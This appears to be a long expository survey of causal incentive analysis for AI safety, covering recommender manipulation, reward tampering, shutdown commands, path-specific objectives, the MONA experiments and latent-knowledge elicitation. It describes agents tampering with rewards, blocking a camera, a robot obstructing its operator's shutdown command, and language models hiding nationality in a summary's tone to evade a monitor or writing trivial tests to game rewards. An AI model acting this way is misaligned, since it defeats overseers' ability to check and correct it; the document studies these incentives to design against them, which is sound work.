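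In the recommender's graph, only the influenced opinions and the clicks themselves lie on a path from posts to clicks. The original opinions have value of control but aren't on such a path, so the system has no control incentive on them. The clicks must be on one, because a system that couldn't affect its own score would have nothing to optimise. Any useful system therefore has a control incentive on something, and people have to specify which variables it should leave alone.

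In the university's graph, accuracy is the only node that passes. But suppose teachers saw the predicted grades and gave more attention to students with high ones. An arrow would then run from the predicted grade to education, and the model could become more accurate by bringing about the grades it predicts. In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) lists self-fulfilling predictions among the worries that fit this pattern. Others include an advanced system's tendency to protect its own survival or acquire computing power.

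### A recommender with numbers

Suppose a recommender shows a user one of two posts and is trained to maximise the user's clicks, both now and later. A neutral post gets 0.5 clicks now and 0.5 later. A polarising post gets 0.45 clicks now, but it polarises the user's opinion, which raises later clicks to 0.8. Later clicks depend only on the user's opinion.

| Post | User's later opinion | Clicks now | Clicks later | Total |
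|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Polarising | Polarised | 0.45 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Polarising | Held at neutral | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.95 |

The optimal policy is to show the polarising post. The last row is the nested counterfactual, in which the user sees that post but keeps the opinion they would have had after the neutral one. The total falls from 1.25 to 0.95, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion. That is also less than the neutral post would have earned, so the polarising post is worth showing only because it changes the user's opinion.

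The incentive can also be present when the optimal policy polarises nobody. Suppose a polarised user later clicks only 0.52 times on average. The polarising post now yields 0.97 expected clicks in total and the neutral post yields 1.0, so the system should show the neutral one. But if the user saw the neutral post and somehow ended up polarised, the expected total would be 1.02. The incentive on opinion remains because the definition requires only that these two totals for the neutral post differ. Polarisation still increases later clicks, but the polarising post loses more clicks immediately than it gains later.

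A related definition of intent, from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner and from Ward and colleagues, separates the two cases. Roughly, a system intends to influence a variable if some policy it rejected would have done at least as well had the effect on that variable been guaranteed. In the original example, the system chooses the polarising post, which earns 1.25. The neutral post would earn 1.3 if the user's opinion were guaranteed to be polarised, so the system intends to polarise the user. In the second version, the system chooses the neutral post, which earns 1.0. The polarising post would earn 0.95 with a guaranteed neutral opinion, so the system doesn't choose the neutral post for the sake of the user's opinion. Carey shows that intent and instrumental control incentives have the same graph test, so we need the numbers to distinguish them.

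### Tampering with the reward

A reinforcement learning system receives its reward from something in the world, typically a program running on a nearby computer. If the system's actions can reach that program, then the program belongs in the graph as a variable like any other. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, add a node for the implemented reward function, which may differ from the one the designers intended. The graph then has the path

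action → implemented reward function → reward,

so it admits an instrumental control incentive on the reward function.

The running example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. Its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks. With one diamond and three rocks, the most it can earn is 1. If we add a switch to the example that makes each rock count as +1, the agent can flip it, push everything into the goal area and earn 4. Under the original reward function, the same pushing earns 1 − 3 = −2. Changing the reward function therefore adds 6 points to what the agent earns for the same pushing.

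Everitt and colleagues call this reward function tampering. A partly real example is some versions of Super Mario, where certain sequences of moves run arbitrary code from inside the game. A capable player could potentially use them to set the score directly. If people train the reward function by giving feedback, the system may also tamper with it by influencing that feedback. Another kind of tampering leaves the reward function intact but feeds it false information, as when an agent puts a picture of diamonds in front of the camera used to count diamonds. The path then runs from the action through the camera image to the reward.

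The intended way to earn reward is also a path, from the action through the position of the diamonds to the reward. We can distinguish it from the tampering paths only because we know what the nodes stand for, since the paths all look alike in the graph. The same difficulty arose with addresses and skin colour in the fairness analysis.

A system that makes several decisions can also have an incentive to influence a variable that affects the reward only through the system's later actions. Everitt and colleagues note that such influence is useful only for making the variable more informative. For example, a recommender might start with a post on an unusual subject because the user's reaction will help it choose the next ten posts. This could be harmless, and it gives the system no incentive to prefer one reaction to another.

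### Earning the approval of someone who can be misled

Many systems are trained on a person's approval. The person can approve only of what they believe the system has done, so two paths lead from the action to the reward:

action → quality of the work → reviewer's belief → approval

action → reviewer's belief → approval

In an invented example, a coding assistant can attempt a careful repair that works 70% of the time or a quick one that works 40% of the time. The reviewer approves whenever the repair seems to work. The careful repair seems to work exactly when it does, but the quick one comes with a misleading explanation that makes it seem to work 95% of the time. Training for approval therefore rewards the quick repair more, even though it works less often. If we held the reviewer's belief at what it would have been after the careful repair, approval of the quick repair would drop from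 95% to 70%. This drop shows that the assistant has an incentive to influence the reviewer's belief.

But the assistant would still have an incentive to influence the reviewer's belief if it couldn't mislead anyone. It could then gain approval only by writing code that works, and the reviewer's belief would still lie between its action and its reward. So we can't tell from a flagged belief node whether training rewards good work or deception. To find out, we have to check whether the action can change the belief without changing the quality of the work.

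Everitt and colleagues connect this kind of incentive to Stuart Russell's hypothesis that an advanced AI system would try to manipulate its objective or its human overseer. In a causal graph, such a system would have an instrumental control incentive on the objective function or the overseer's behaviour.

### When we want the system to respond

A response incentive on race is a warning sign, but designers want one on a shutdown command. If a policy can be optimal without responding to the command, we can't rely on training to produce one that responds.

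Suppose a warehouse robot earns 10 points for each job it finishes. It can hear the operator's shutdown command, but the command has no bearing on its score, so the command is not a requisite observation and an optimal robot can ignore it. The designers could make it requisite by deducting 20 points if the robot keeps working after the command. The robot then gets 0 for stopping and −10 for finishing, so every optimal policy stops. The command can also be requisite without a penalty if the robot's score depends on avoiding accidents, because the operator may have noticed a danger that the robot hasn't.

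The same change can create an unwanted control incentive. If the operator gives the command on 30% of jobs, the obedient robot averages 7 points. Suppose the robot could park a pallet in front of the operator's window beforehand, so that the operator never sees a reason to stop it. It would lose 1 point for doing so but would then average 9 points. If the pallet didn't affect how often the command came, the robot would average only 7 − 1 = 6. The robot therefore gains from the pallet only because it prevents the command, so it now has an instrumental control incentive on the command. Before the penalty, the robot could ignore the command, so it had nothing to gain from preventing it.

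An incentive at one decision can thus depend on what the system does at another. Carey gives the example of a lock whose code is 9, 9. If the system enters 9 first, the second digit matters, but if it enters 8 first, no second digit will open the lock.

A response incentive is also much weaker than obedience. It requires only that the command change some decision, so a robot that responded to the command by working faster would have one. According to Carey's thesis, a system is guaranteed not to harm its overseer if the system is obedient and cautious and the overseer is vigilant. Obedience alone isn't enough, because an obedient system might still influence whether anybody gives the command, or leave copies of itself running after it shuts down.

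### Side effects

Polarisation is merely a side effect if it adds no clicks. Suppose the polarising post earns 0.6 clicks now, and users click 0.5 times later whatever their opinions are. The system should show the polarising post, because it earns 1.1 clicks in total and the alternative earns 1.0. If we hold the user's opinion at neutral, the total is still 1.1, so the system has no instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion, even though it polarises every user. Carey points out that this could happen with real recommenders if the most persuasive videos are also the ones that users initially prefer to click on.

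Carey introduced impact incentives to cover such cases. We choose a baseline policy $\pi'$, such as always showing neutral posts, and a measure $\delta$ of how far apart two outcomes are. There is an impact incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi$, the average distance

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(X^{\pi}, X^{\pi'})\big]$$

exceeds some threshold, where $X^{\pi}$ is the value of $X$ under policy $\pi$. If polarising a user counts as a distance of 1, the distance in this example is 1, because the optimal policy polarises everybody and the baseline nobody.

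A graph admits an impact incentive on $X$ if and only if the decision has directed paths both to $X$ and to some utility node. Unlike the test for control incentives, this one doesn't require a path from $X$ to the utility. If the decision can't affect $X$, no policy can move it away from the baseline. If the decision can't affect the utility, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, so training doesn't reward departing from it. To prove completeness, we copy the decision along both paths. Every optimal policy must then choose 1 to score, which also sets $X$ to 1, while the baseline that always chooses 0 leaves $X$ at 0.

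Carey describes impact incentives as broader than control incentives, because they also cover side effects. This is true of the graph tests, but in a particular model it depends on the baseline. For example, when polarised users later clicked only 0.52 times, there was a control incentive on opinion, but the optimal policy was to show the neutral post, which had no impact on opinion relative to a neutral baseline.

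Whether an influence counts as an incentive or a side effect also depends on what we treat as the decision maker. Carey shows this with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which the system learns to predict the total reward that each action leads to and picks the action with the highest prediction. Suppose the original recommender works this way, with learned predictions of 1.0 for the neutral post and 1.25 for the polarising one. If we draw the whole learner as the decision maker and clicks as its utility, the user's opinion lies on a path to the utility. But if we draw only the part that picks posts, its utility is the predicted number of clicks, which depends directly on the post. The opinion is then no longer on the path, so polarisation becomes a side effect. The system is the same in both cases, and it still shows the polarising post because polarised users click more.

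It therefore seems safer to include the whole training process in the graph than to analyse one component with its own objective. Carey doesn't claim to have solved the general problem, because methods for identifying which variables are decisions still depend on how the analyst describes the system.

### Armstrong and Gorman's objection

One way to remove the control incentive on a user's opinion is to reward the recommender for the clicks the user would have given had their opinion not changed, which removes the path from opinion to utility. Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, argue that the system may still manipulate the user if another variable carries the same information as the opinion.

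In one example, a mobile game chooses opponents for new players and profits when players buy items. A new player who loses to somebody with a spectacular and expensive weapon may conclude that the weapon won the match and buy one. Suppose a longsword and a more spectacular, more expensive mace are equally effective, and the player knows this at first. Losing to a mace makes the player overrate maces, but it also teaches them something about how to fight with one.

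The designers now tell the system to predict what players would buy if their ranking of the weapons had not changed. For that, it has to fill in the last row of this table:

| Opponent's weapon | What the player learns to use | Player's ranking | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Longsword | Equal | Longsword |
| Mace | Mace | Mace is better | Mace |
| Mace | Mace | Equal | Never observed |

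If the system has learned that purchases follow the ranking, it will predict a longsword and gain nothing from choosing an opponent with a mace. But the data are equally consistent with purchases following the player's skill. If the system has learned that instead, it will predict a mace and keep matching new players against opponents who carry one. These players will end up with the same inflated view of maces as before.

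More varied data might include a few players who learned to use the mace without overrating it, but they would be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who doesn't notice how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then choose everyone's opponents based on what the artist did.

The objection is consistent with the theorem. If skill drives purchases, the system has a control incentive on skill, and the change in ranking is a side effect. If ranking drives purchases, the system is pursuing the new objective with a mistaken model of the players, and the theorem covers only policies that are optimal under the true model. The player is no better off either way. The researchers who defined these incentives agreed in reply that a variable without a control incentive may still be open to influence, particularly when it is statistically dependent on the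 utility. They had added "instrumental" to the incentive's name to distinguish it more clearly from side effects. Armstrong thought the problem was more serious, because such a system can learn to behave just as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose.

Koen Holtman, who had developed a similar design, was more optimistic in a comment under the post. He considered a recommender that shows five posts in sequence, where the user sees each post only after clicking on the one before. A user clicks on any cat post with probability 0.5. They click on a first panda post with probability only 0.4, but doing so makes them so keen on pandas that they click on all the rest. Five panda posts therefore earn 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts about 0.97. If the system must assume that the user's opinion of pandas never changes, its estimate for the panda posts falls to about 0.66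 clicks, so it shows the cat posts instead. The new objective removes the reward for changing the user's mind here, because the system can predict what an unchanged user would do. But Holtman added that if every available post changes people's opinions, the recommender will change them whichever posts it shows.

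## How can the objective be changed to remove an unsafe incentive?

A recommender gains from changing a user's opinions because its reward is the user's actual clicks, which depend on the changed opinions. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding it for predicted clicks instead. The designers first train a model of the user's tastes and freeze it. The recommender's reward is then the number of clicks this model predicts for the posts it shows. The posts still affect the user's opinions, but no path leads from the changed opinions to the reward. The recommender keeps a control incentive on the predicted clicks, so it still looks for posts that the user would like.

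In the earlier numerical example, the polarising post received 1.25 clicks in total and the neutral post 1.0, because polarised users click more later. A frozen model of the original, neutral user predicts the same number of later clicks whichever post comes first. This lowers the polarising post's total to 0.95, so the recommender shows the neutral post.

The frozen model must not have learned how earlier posts change people. If the designers trained it on ordinary browsing histories, in which users saw one post after another, it could learn that people click more after seeing a polarising post. Its estimate for that post would again be 1.25, and the recommender would polarise its users as before. To avoid this, Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own.

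### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalises this repair. It divides the environment into parts that designers can sensibly write a reward for and parts that the system should have no incentive to control, which it calls delicate state. Delicate state, such as a person's political beliefs, is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence.

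A reward might be hard to write for several reasons. It may be wrong to rank people's political views, or the designers may not trust their own ranking. The law may forbid the obvious reward, as when a trading system would be rewarded for moving a market price. If the delicate state is the program that computes the reward, a rule against changing the program is hard to enforce, because the changed program might no longer apply the rule. Leaving the delicate state out of the reward doesn't solve the problem, since a recommender rewarded only for clicks can still use people's opinions to get them.

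The solution uses path-specific effects, which the fairness researchers used to measure how much of race's influence travels along an unfair path. Here, the designers train the system on the part of its influence that travels along acceptable paths. Let $a$ be the action under consideration, $\bar{a}$ a default action and $Z$ the delicate state. The path-specific objective is

$$\mathcal{U}_{a,\,Z_{\bar{a}}},$$

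the utility if the system took action $a$ but the delicate state followed the course it would have taken after $\bar{a}$. (The full definition also subtracts the utility of the default action, which is the same for every $a$ and so doesn't affect the choice. If the system will act again, we also have to assume a policy for its later actions.)

If the default is the neutral post, this objective gives the polarising post a value of 0.95, as a good frozen model does. In the graph, it removes the arrows into the delicate state from the action and from everything else that the action changes. No path then runs from the action through the delicate state to the utility, so there is no control incentive on the delicate state. The arrows are removed only in the graph that defines the training objective, and posts still change opinions in the real world.

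Designers have to estimate the default course, and Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to do it. They consider using a baseline policy the most principled. For a recommender, that might mean simulating how a user's opinions would develop if the posts were random. Designers who can't simulate this can write a rule for how opinions tend to drift on their own. The simplest method, which the frozen preference model uses, is to hold the delicate state at a fixed value, such as its present one. This is reasonable if the state would have changed little anyway.

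Whichever method designers choose, the estimate must not depend, even indirectly, on the action the system actually takes, because that would restore the path they removed. If they used the opinions that the system's own posts produce as the estimate, they would be back to ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Why experiments are not enough

For a single step, designers can estimate the path-specific objective from experiments. They measure how an action affects the rest of the environment, measure how the default action affects the delicate state, and combine the two. This generally fails over several steps because the rest of the environment starts to influence the delicate state.

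Suppose a candidate post and a default post each bring half of all users back the next day. Users who come back become polarised. A user clicks once if they have come back and are polarised, and otherwise doesn't click. The path-specific objective depends on whether a user would come back after the candidate post and whether they would have become polarised after the default post, so we need the share of users who would come back whichever post they saw.

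If both posts appeal to the same people, that share is one half. If they appeal to opposite halves of the audience, it is zero. Experiments can't distinguish these cases, since half the users come back and click whichever post we test, and nobody can see both posts for the first time. Coming back is the source of the trouble. It affects clicks along a path that we want to count and also along one, through polarisation, that we want to leave out. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2005 that a variable of this kind makes a path-specific effect impossible to identify from experiments. (The condition as Farquhar and colleagues print it contains a stray "no", but their example makes the meaning clear.)

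A simulator avoids the problem because designers can run the same simulated user twice, with the same random draws, and show a different post each time. The answer then depends on how the simulator's programmers related the two responses, which no data on real users could confirm. A bad estimate still removes the control incentive, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the system's action, but the system may pursue a poor version of the objective its designers intended.

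### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The agent can take a long path, which gets it there late, or a short path beside a river. A person is standing on the short path, and the agent can knock them into the water. The person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
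|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1, task ends | Reward 1, task ends |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, task ends |
| Barge | Person falls in, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

A standard agent barges, takes the short path and gets a reward of 10. The path-specific agent evaluates its plans as if the person will stay on the path whatever the agent does. It therefore assigns no value to the short path, even after barging, and takes the long path, which gets it a reward of 1.

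If the person falls in for some other reason, the path-specific agent takes the short path, because it responds to where the person actually is at each step. To show this, Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes pushed the person by accident. Its average reward was 1.43. They also calculated a score that deducts 11 points for every push, to represent what the designers care about. On that score, the agent averaged 0.9, compared with −1 for the standard agent. They think we often want this flexibility, since an agent that refused the short path after an accident would do worse without helping anyone.

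An objective that removes the incentive to do harm through a variable also removes the incentive to do good through it, a drawback the example leaves out. If the agent could pull the person out of the river, the path-specific objective would give it no reason to do so, because a rescue also changes the delicate state.

### A simulated recommender

The main experiment used a simulated recommender built by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, which has ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who click visit more often, and all users become more interested in the topics they see. A population of neural networks learns to predict clicks. Every ten steps, the training procedure replaces the worst networks with copies of the best. This copying creates the unsafe incentive, because a network can do well partly by making its users more predictable.

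Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate but not loyalty, because they thought a service may properly earn loyalty by being good. They changed the score that decides which networks get copied, so that each network was scored as if its users' preferences had followed a default course. They tried all three kinds of default. One held preferences at their starting values, another simulated the effect of random recommendations, and the third assumed that each user's preference for their favourite topic grew slightly stronger at every step.

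Over 100 random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. The baseline policy did slightly better than the other two. Loyalty changed about as much as before, as intended, and training took less than 15% longer. The experiment favoured the method in one respect, because the researchers had the exact simulator and could observe every user's preferences directly. A real platform would have to infer those preferences from clicks.

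Users' preferences still drifted under every version, even when the recommendations were completely random, because users in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics repeatedly, so it changes their preferences faster than a random one does, even without an incentive to change them.

### Stability

Removing an incentive therefore makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that behaviour is unlikely to harm it unless it aims to change it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable delicate state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while others try to influence them from many directions. A reward program that runs on an isolated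 computer may be stable too.

It is hard to prove that a state is stable, but a single example can show that it is unstable. The side-effect recommender from the previous section shows that opinions can be unstable. Its polarising post earned more clicks than the neutral one even with opinions held at neutral, so the system still polarises everybody under the path-specific objective.

Stability also depends on the system. A state that withstands ordinary behaviour may not withstand the strange behaviour of a powerful optimiser. Designers who doubt that a state is stable could penalise every change to it, whatever the cause. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish their method from such penalties. A penalty would discourage side effects, but it would also discourage harmless changes unless somebody specified which changes were harmful. That is hard to specify, which is why the state was called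 delicate.

### Earlier remedies for reward tampering

Several proposals for preventing a system from tampering with its own reward are path-specific objectives with different default courses. In decoupled approval, which Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020, a supervisor rates a different action from the one the system carried out.

An invented example shows why this helps. Honest work deserves a rating of 1 and tampering a rating of 0, but whenever the system tampers, every rating comes out as 10. Ordinary training gives tampering 10 and work 1. Under decoupled approval, the system draws two actions independently from its current policy, carries out the first and receives a rating for the second. If it tampers 20% of the time, the average ratings are

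$$0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.8 \text{ for work}, \qquad 0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 0 = 2 \text{ for tampering},$$

so training favours work. The delicate state here is the rating mechanism, and the default course comes from a separate draw from the system's own policy.

The example depends on tampering raising both ratings equally. If tampering could raise only its own rating, work would average 1 and tampering would average 2, so training would favour tampering again. *MONA* notes that decoupled approval needs stronger assumptions than the paper's own method does.

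In current-reward optimisation, the agent judges future outcomes by the reward function it has now, even if it expects to have a different one by then. In the earlier grid example, the agent could flip a switch that made rocks add to its reward and then push everything into the goal area. Under the current reward function, that plan is worth −2, while pushing in only the diamond is worth 1.

Counterfactual reward instead scores the agent with the reward function its supervisors would have ended up with if the agent had followed a default, or baseline, policy. The two methods differ when people plan to correct the reward function. If the designers are going to decide tomorrow that they want rocks after all, whatever the agent does, counterfactual reward gives the agent a reason to prepare for that today, while current-reward optimisation gives it none until the change has happened. Neither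 method rewards the agent for causing the change.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that all of these proposals need the stability condition, a need nobody had acknowledged. An agent with no incentive to alter its reward program could still damage it by accident.

### Short-sighted training, far-sighted approval

The methods so far require designers to say in advance which variables are delicate. The training method in *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") instead cuts the path at a point in time. It targets multi-step reward hacking. In reward hacking, a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. In the multi-step kind, an early action earns nothing by itself but prepares for a later one that does.

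Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action for the sake of all the rewards that follow it:

$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\Big],$$

where $s_i$ is the situation at step $i$, $a_i$ the action and $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards. MONA replaces the sum with an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later:

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i).$$

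The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is the approval. An agent trained this way can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see at each step why it is a good idea.

The proof that this removes the incentive uses the control-incentive test from the previous section. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, every later state lies on a path from the action to some later reward. Under MONA, later rewards are no longer utilities of the current action, so no such path exists. The agent keeps a control incentive on its immediate situation, its immediate reward and the approval, so it can still gain from misleading the overseer about the current step. *MONA* treats the frozen preference model as a special case in which approval is the only reward.

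#### The experiments

In the first experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward for writing correct tests, even if they covered little of the problem, and another for the share of the tests that its code passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning also reinforces choices of tests that increase the second reward, so the model learns to write tests that are easy to pass. After about 500 training steps, a model trained this way would write the same test ten times. When asked to sort a list, for example, it tested only a list already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged.

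The researchers trained ten models with each method, using the same rewards. The MONA models earned less training reward, but their code did better on a separate set of good tests. The researchers had prompted the model to program badly at first so that it had room to improve, and they acknowledge that this may have subtly affected learning.

The second experiment concerned both fairness and safety. A model summarised a loan application and then approved or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that the rewarded decision matched the applicant's cash flow in 70% of cases and their nationality in every case. That decision earned a reward of 1 and the other earned −1, so the best possible average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

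Models trained in the ordinary way scored above 0.4 while incurring almost no penalties from the monitor. They had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. They made the same finances sound more worrying if the applicant was English, the nationality that the data marked for rejection, than if she was Welsh. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, these models did much worse, which confirmed that nationality was affecting their decisions. The MONA models scored about 0.4, and the swap made no difference to them. There were five training runs for each method.

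In the third experiment, an agent in a small grid had to push one box into a hole. A camera monitored the hole and ended the task as soon as a box went in. An agent trained to look many steps ahead blocked the camera with one box and then collected a reward for each of the two boxes. The MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped. In a further test, an agent that initially always blocked the camera stopped doing so after training with MONA. This suggests that the method changes which behaviour training rewards, as well as which behaviour the agent tries.

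#### What the overseer may look at

MONA works only if approval doesn't depend on what actually happens next. In a variation on the loan experiment, the researchers based a summary's approval on whether a frozen copy of the model, given that summary, made a decision that earned a reward. Nationality reappeared in the summaries because this approval restored the path from the summary through the decision to the reward, even though training was still short-sighted. It is natural for a company to judge each step by its results, but doing so could undo the protection in the same way.

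The method also can't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming experiment, a model could still write code that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. MONA also gives up good plans that no overseer understands. The researchers' example is a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, that looked like a blunder to expert players but proved to be brilliant. If the approval reflects how well an expert would do from each position, MONA does at least as well as that expert, but ordinary reinforcement learning will usually earn more reward. The researchers proposed MONA for future systems whose plans people can't reliably check, and did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

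### Graders that do not see the chain of thought

A language model's chain of thought is the text it writes while working towards an answer. OpenAI keeps this text from the automated graders that score its models during reinforcement learning, as it describes in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026). We can read this practice as a cut path, though that is an interpretation in the terms of this literature rather than OpenAI's own account. If the grader could see the chain of thought, there would be a direct path

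chain of thought → grade,

and training would reward reasoning that looks good to the grader. Hiding the text removes this path. It leaves another one,

chain of thought → answer → grade,

which has to stay, since a chain of thought that didn't affect the answer would be useless. Training therefore still shapes the text, and nothing on the remaining path rewards keeping it readable.

*Safety overview: GPT‑6 Astra* (September 2026) reports a fall in the monitorability of OpenAI's flagship model, meaning how well an observer can tell what the model is doing from its chain of thought. If OpenAI hid the chain of thought from graders when training Astra, the fall can't have come from the path that this practice cuts. It might be a side effect of training for better answers, in which case readability is not a stable property. The graph doesn't show whether this happened, and other causes are possible,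 such as a change in the model's design or in how OpenAI measures monitorability.

The loan experiment gives some reason to take the side effect seriously. The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The model still conveyed nationality through tone without mentioning it. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training, and that this reluctance shaped what it learned. So a model can learn to hide information in its text without any pressure from a monitor to do so.

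### Questions that the overseer cannot check

All the repairs above remove a path from the graph. Developers who want to reward a system for honest answers about something they can't observe would need to add one. Suppose they ask the system whether a piece of code contains a hidden flaw. They can't base the reward on the flaw itself, so the graph can't have an arrow from the flaw to the reward. The reward has to depend on what an evaluator, such as a software engineer, believes after looking at the code.

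*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves two results about this situation. It counts an answer as honest if that answer is the most probable one given the system's own beliefs. An evaluation simulator instead gives the answer that the evaluator would consider correct.

The first result covers evaluators who make mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict. If the engineer always misses a certain timing bug, the system gets more reward for calling the code correct than for reporting the bug. Every system that is optimal for this reward is then an evaluation simulator. The theorem holds for almost all environments that meet certain conditions. One condition is that the system's answer influences nothing else that affects the reward.

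The second result applies even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. Suppose the engineer labels all the training code correctly but would miss subtler bugs elsewhere. On the training code, telling the truth and predicting the engineer's label give the same answers, so they earn the same reward. A training method that accepts any system with optimal behaviour may therefore produce a system that does either, and the difference appears only when the system is asked about code the engineer would mislabel.

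The system in these results is dishonest because it responds to signs of what the evaluator will miss. It doesn't have to manipulate anybody for the results to hold. In the formal model, its answer has no effect on what the evaluator believes, so it has no control incentive on those beliefs. Path-specific objectives and MONA remove incentives to influence things, so they don't address this kind of dishonesty.

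The second theorem shows that a dishonest system is possible, not that it is likely. A real training method might favour honesty, for instance if honest answers were easier to learn than a model of the evaluator's blind spots. The paper suggests basing feedback on interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, rather than on behaviour alone. Better evaluators would also help by reducing the number of situations in which honesty and simulation lead to different answers, but the theorem still applies if even one remains.

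## What changes when decisions repeat and alter the people they judge?

The graph tests for response and control incentives assume that the system makes a single decision. But many systems make repeated decisions about the same people, and each decision can change a person before the next one. For example, a lender that gave someone a loan last year now sees a credit record that the loan has affected.

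When a system makes several decisions, an incentive at one of them can depend on what the system does at the others, as with the second digit of the combination lock. Carey therefore fixes the rule, or policy, that the system follows at every other decision. Those decisions become ordinary nodes with their own equations, which leaves a problem with one decision. The result can depend on which policies are fixed, so Carey distinguishes four versions of each incentive. It may be present under every policy, under every optimal policy, under at least one optimal policy, or under at least one policy, optimal or not.

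If an incentive is present in any of these senses, it is present under at least one policy. The one-decision test covers that case when the other decisions are treated as ordinary nodes, because an ordinary node can have any equation, including any rule the system might follow for that decision. So if the test finds no incentive, none of the four versions is possible. A positive finding is weaker than it is with a single decision, because the incentive may exist only when the system makes its other decisions badly.

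### What a system needs to see, and when

More is known about value of information. Suppose a hospital system chooses a scan and then writes a report, scoring a point if the report names the right organ. A referral note names that organ, which is equally likely to be the heart or the lungs. If the system can read the note when writing the report, it gains nothing by also reading it before choosing the scan.

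Now suppose it can scan only one organ, and each organ is equally likely to be healthy or diseased. It scores one point for reporting on the organ in the note and another for getting the reported organ's condition right. If it reads the note before choosing the scan, it always scores 2. If it reads the note only afterwards, half the time it will have scanned the wrong organ and have to guess, so it averages 1.75. Reading the note early now adds 0.25 points to its average score.

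This is a version of a construction by van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*. They join such problems, one for each decision, to prove the first complete test for several decisions. Like the one-decision test, theirs deletes the links from observations that are not requisite, but it then checks the remaining links again, because one deletion can make another link useless. The order of the deletions makes no difference. An observation can have value of information if and only if its link remains after all the deletions.

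The test requires sufficient recall, which means the best rule for a later decision never depends on which rules the earlier decisions followed. A system that remembers all its past observations and decisions meets this condition. The test applies only to observations of the environment, not to a system's memory of its own decisions. For instance, a system doesn't need to remember its first decision if the best first decision is the same every time. Van Merwijk and colleagues left response incentives and control incentives over several decisions to future work.

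Systems with limited memory can lack sufficient recall. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) gives an example in which a system makes its first decision after seeing how a coin landed. Its second decision is to name the side, but by then it can see only the first decision. If the first decision copies the coin, the system can always name the right side, whereas it would be right half the time without seeing that decision. The first decision serves as a message whose meaning depends on the rule that produced it.

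The loan experiment in *MONA* had the same structure, because the summary's tone carried information about the applicant's nationality to the approval step. A fairness audit of that step would not have found nationality among its inputs.

Lee and Bareinboim (2020) give the strongest known test for graphs like these. Carey and colleagues prove that one of its conditions is necessary, but it is not known whether the others are. We can trust the test when it rules out value of information, but it may miss some cases where the graph is enough to rule it out.

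### Drawing one period instead of many

A diagram that shows every round quickly gets large. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, instead draw one period and specify how it repeats. Their structural causal decision process has three parts: a causal model of the period, a variable that discounts later rewards, and a mapping from variables at the end of one period to variables at the start of the next. In a lending model, credit scores after repayment would become the scores on next year's applications.

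The graph also specifies what the system remembers. In standard models of decisions under partial information, the system usually keeps track of everything relevant it has observed. In this framework, it remembers only what the graph passes on to later decisions. How much to remember can itself be a decision, as in a model of an agent that gives up some utility to keep more accurate records.

Benthall and Lujan also show that an analyst can solve the later stage of a problem first when the variables linking the two stages are d-separated from the later utilities, given the later decisions and their observations. In one example, a person decides how much to spend now and how much to save. Savings are the only link between the periods unless the person gets used to a level of spending and so enjoys later spending less. In that case, the later decision must also take past spending into account.

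Solving the stages separately can save a lot of computation. With two stages, 1,000 possible rules for each, and 10 possible values of the linking variables, searching every combination means checking a million cases, while working backwards means checking about 1,000 × 10 + 1,000 = 11,000. But the framework so far covers only one agent and has no test for incentives or fairness. To apply the existing tests, an analyst would still have to draw the rounds separately and fix the rules for all but one decision.

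### Several systems at once

If other systems or people also have goals, the one-decision tests can produce both false positives and false negatives. The tests treat everybody else as part of the environment, which may behave in any way that fits the graph. If we know that another system also acts optimally, we can rule out some of that behaviour, and perhaps some of the incentives that the tests would flag.

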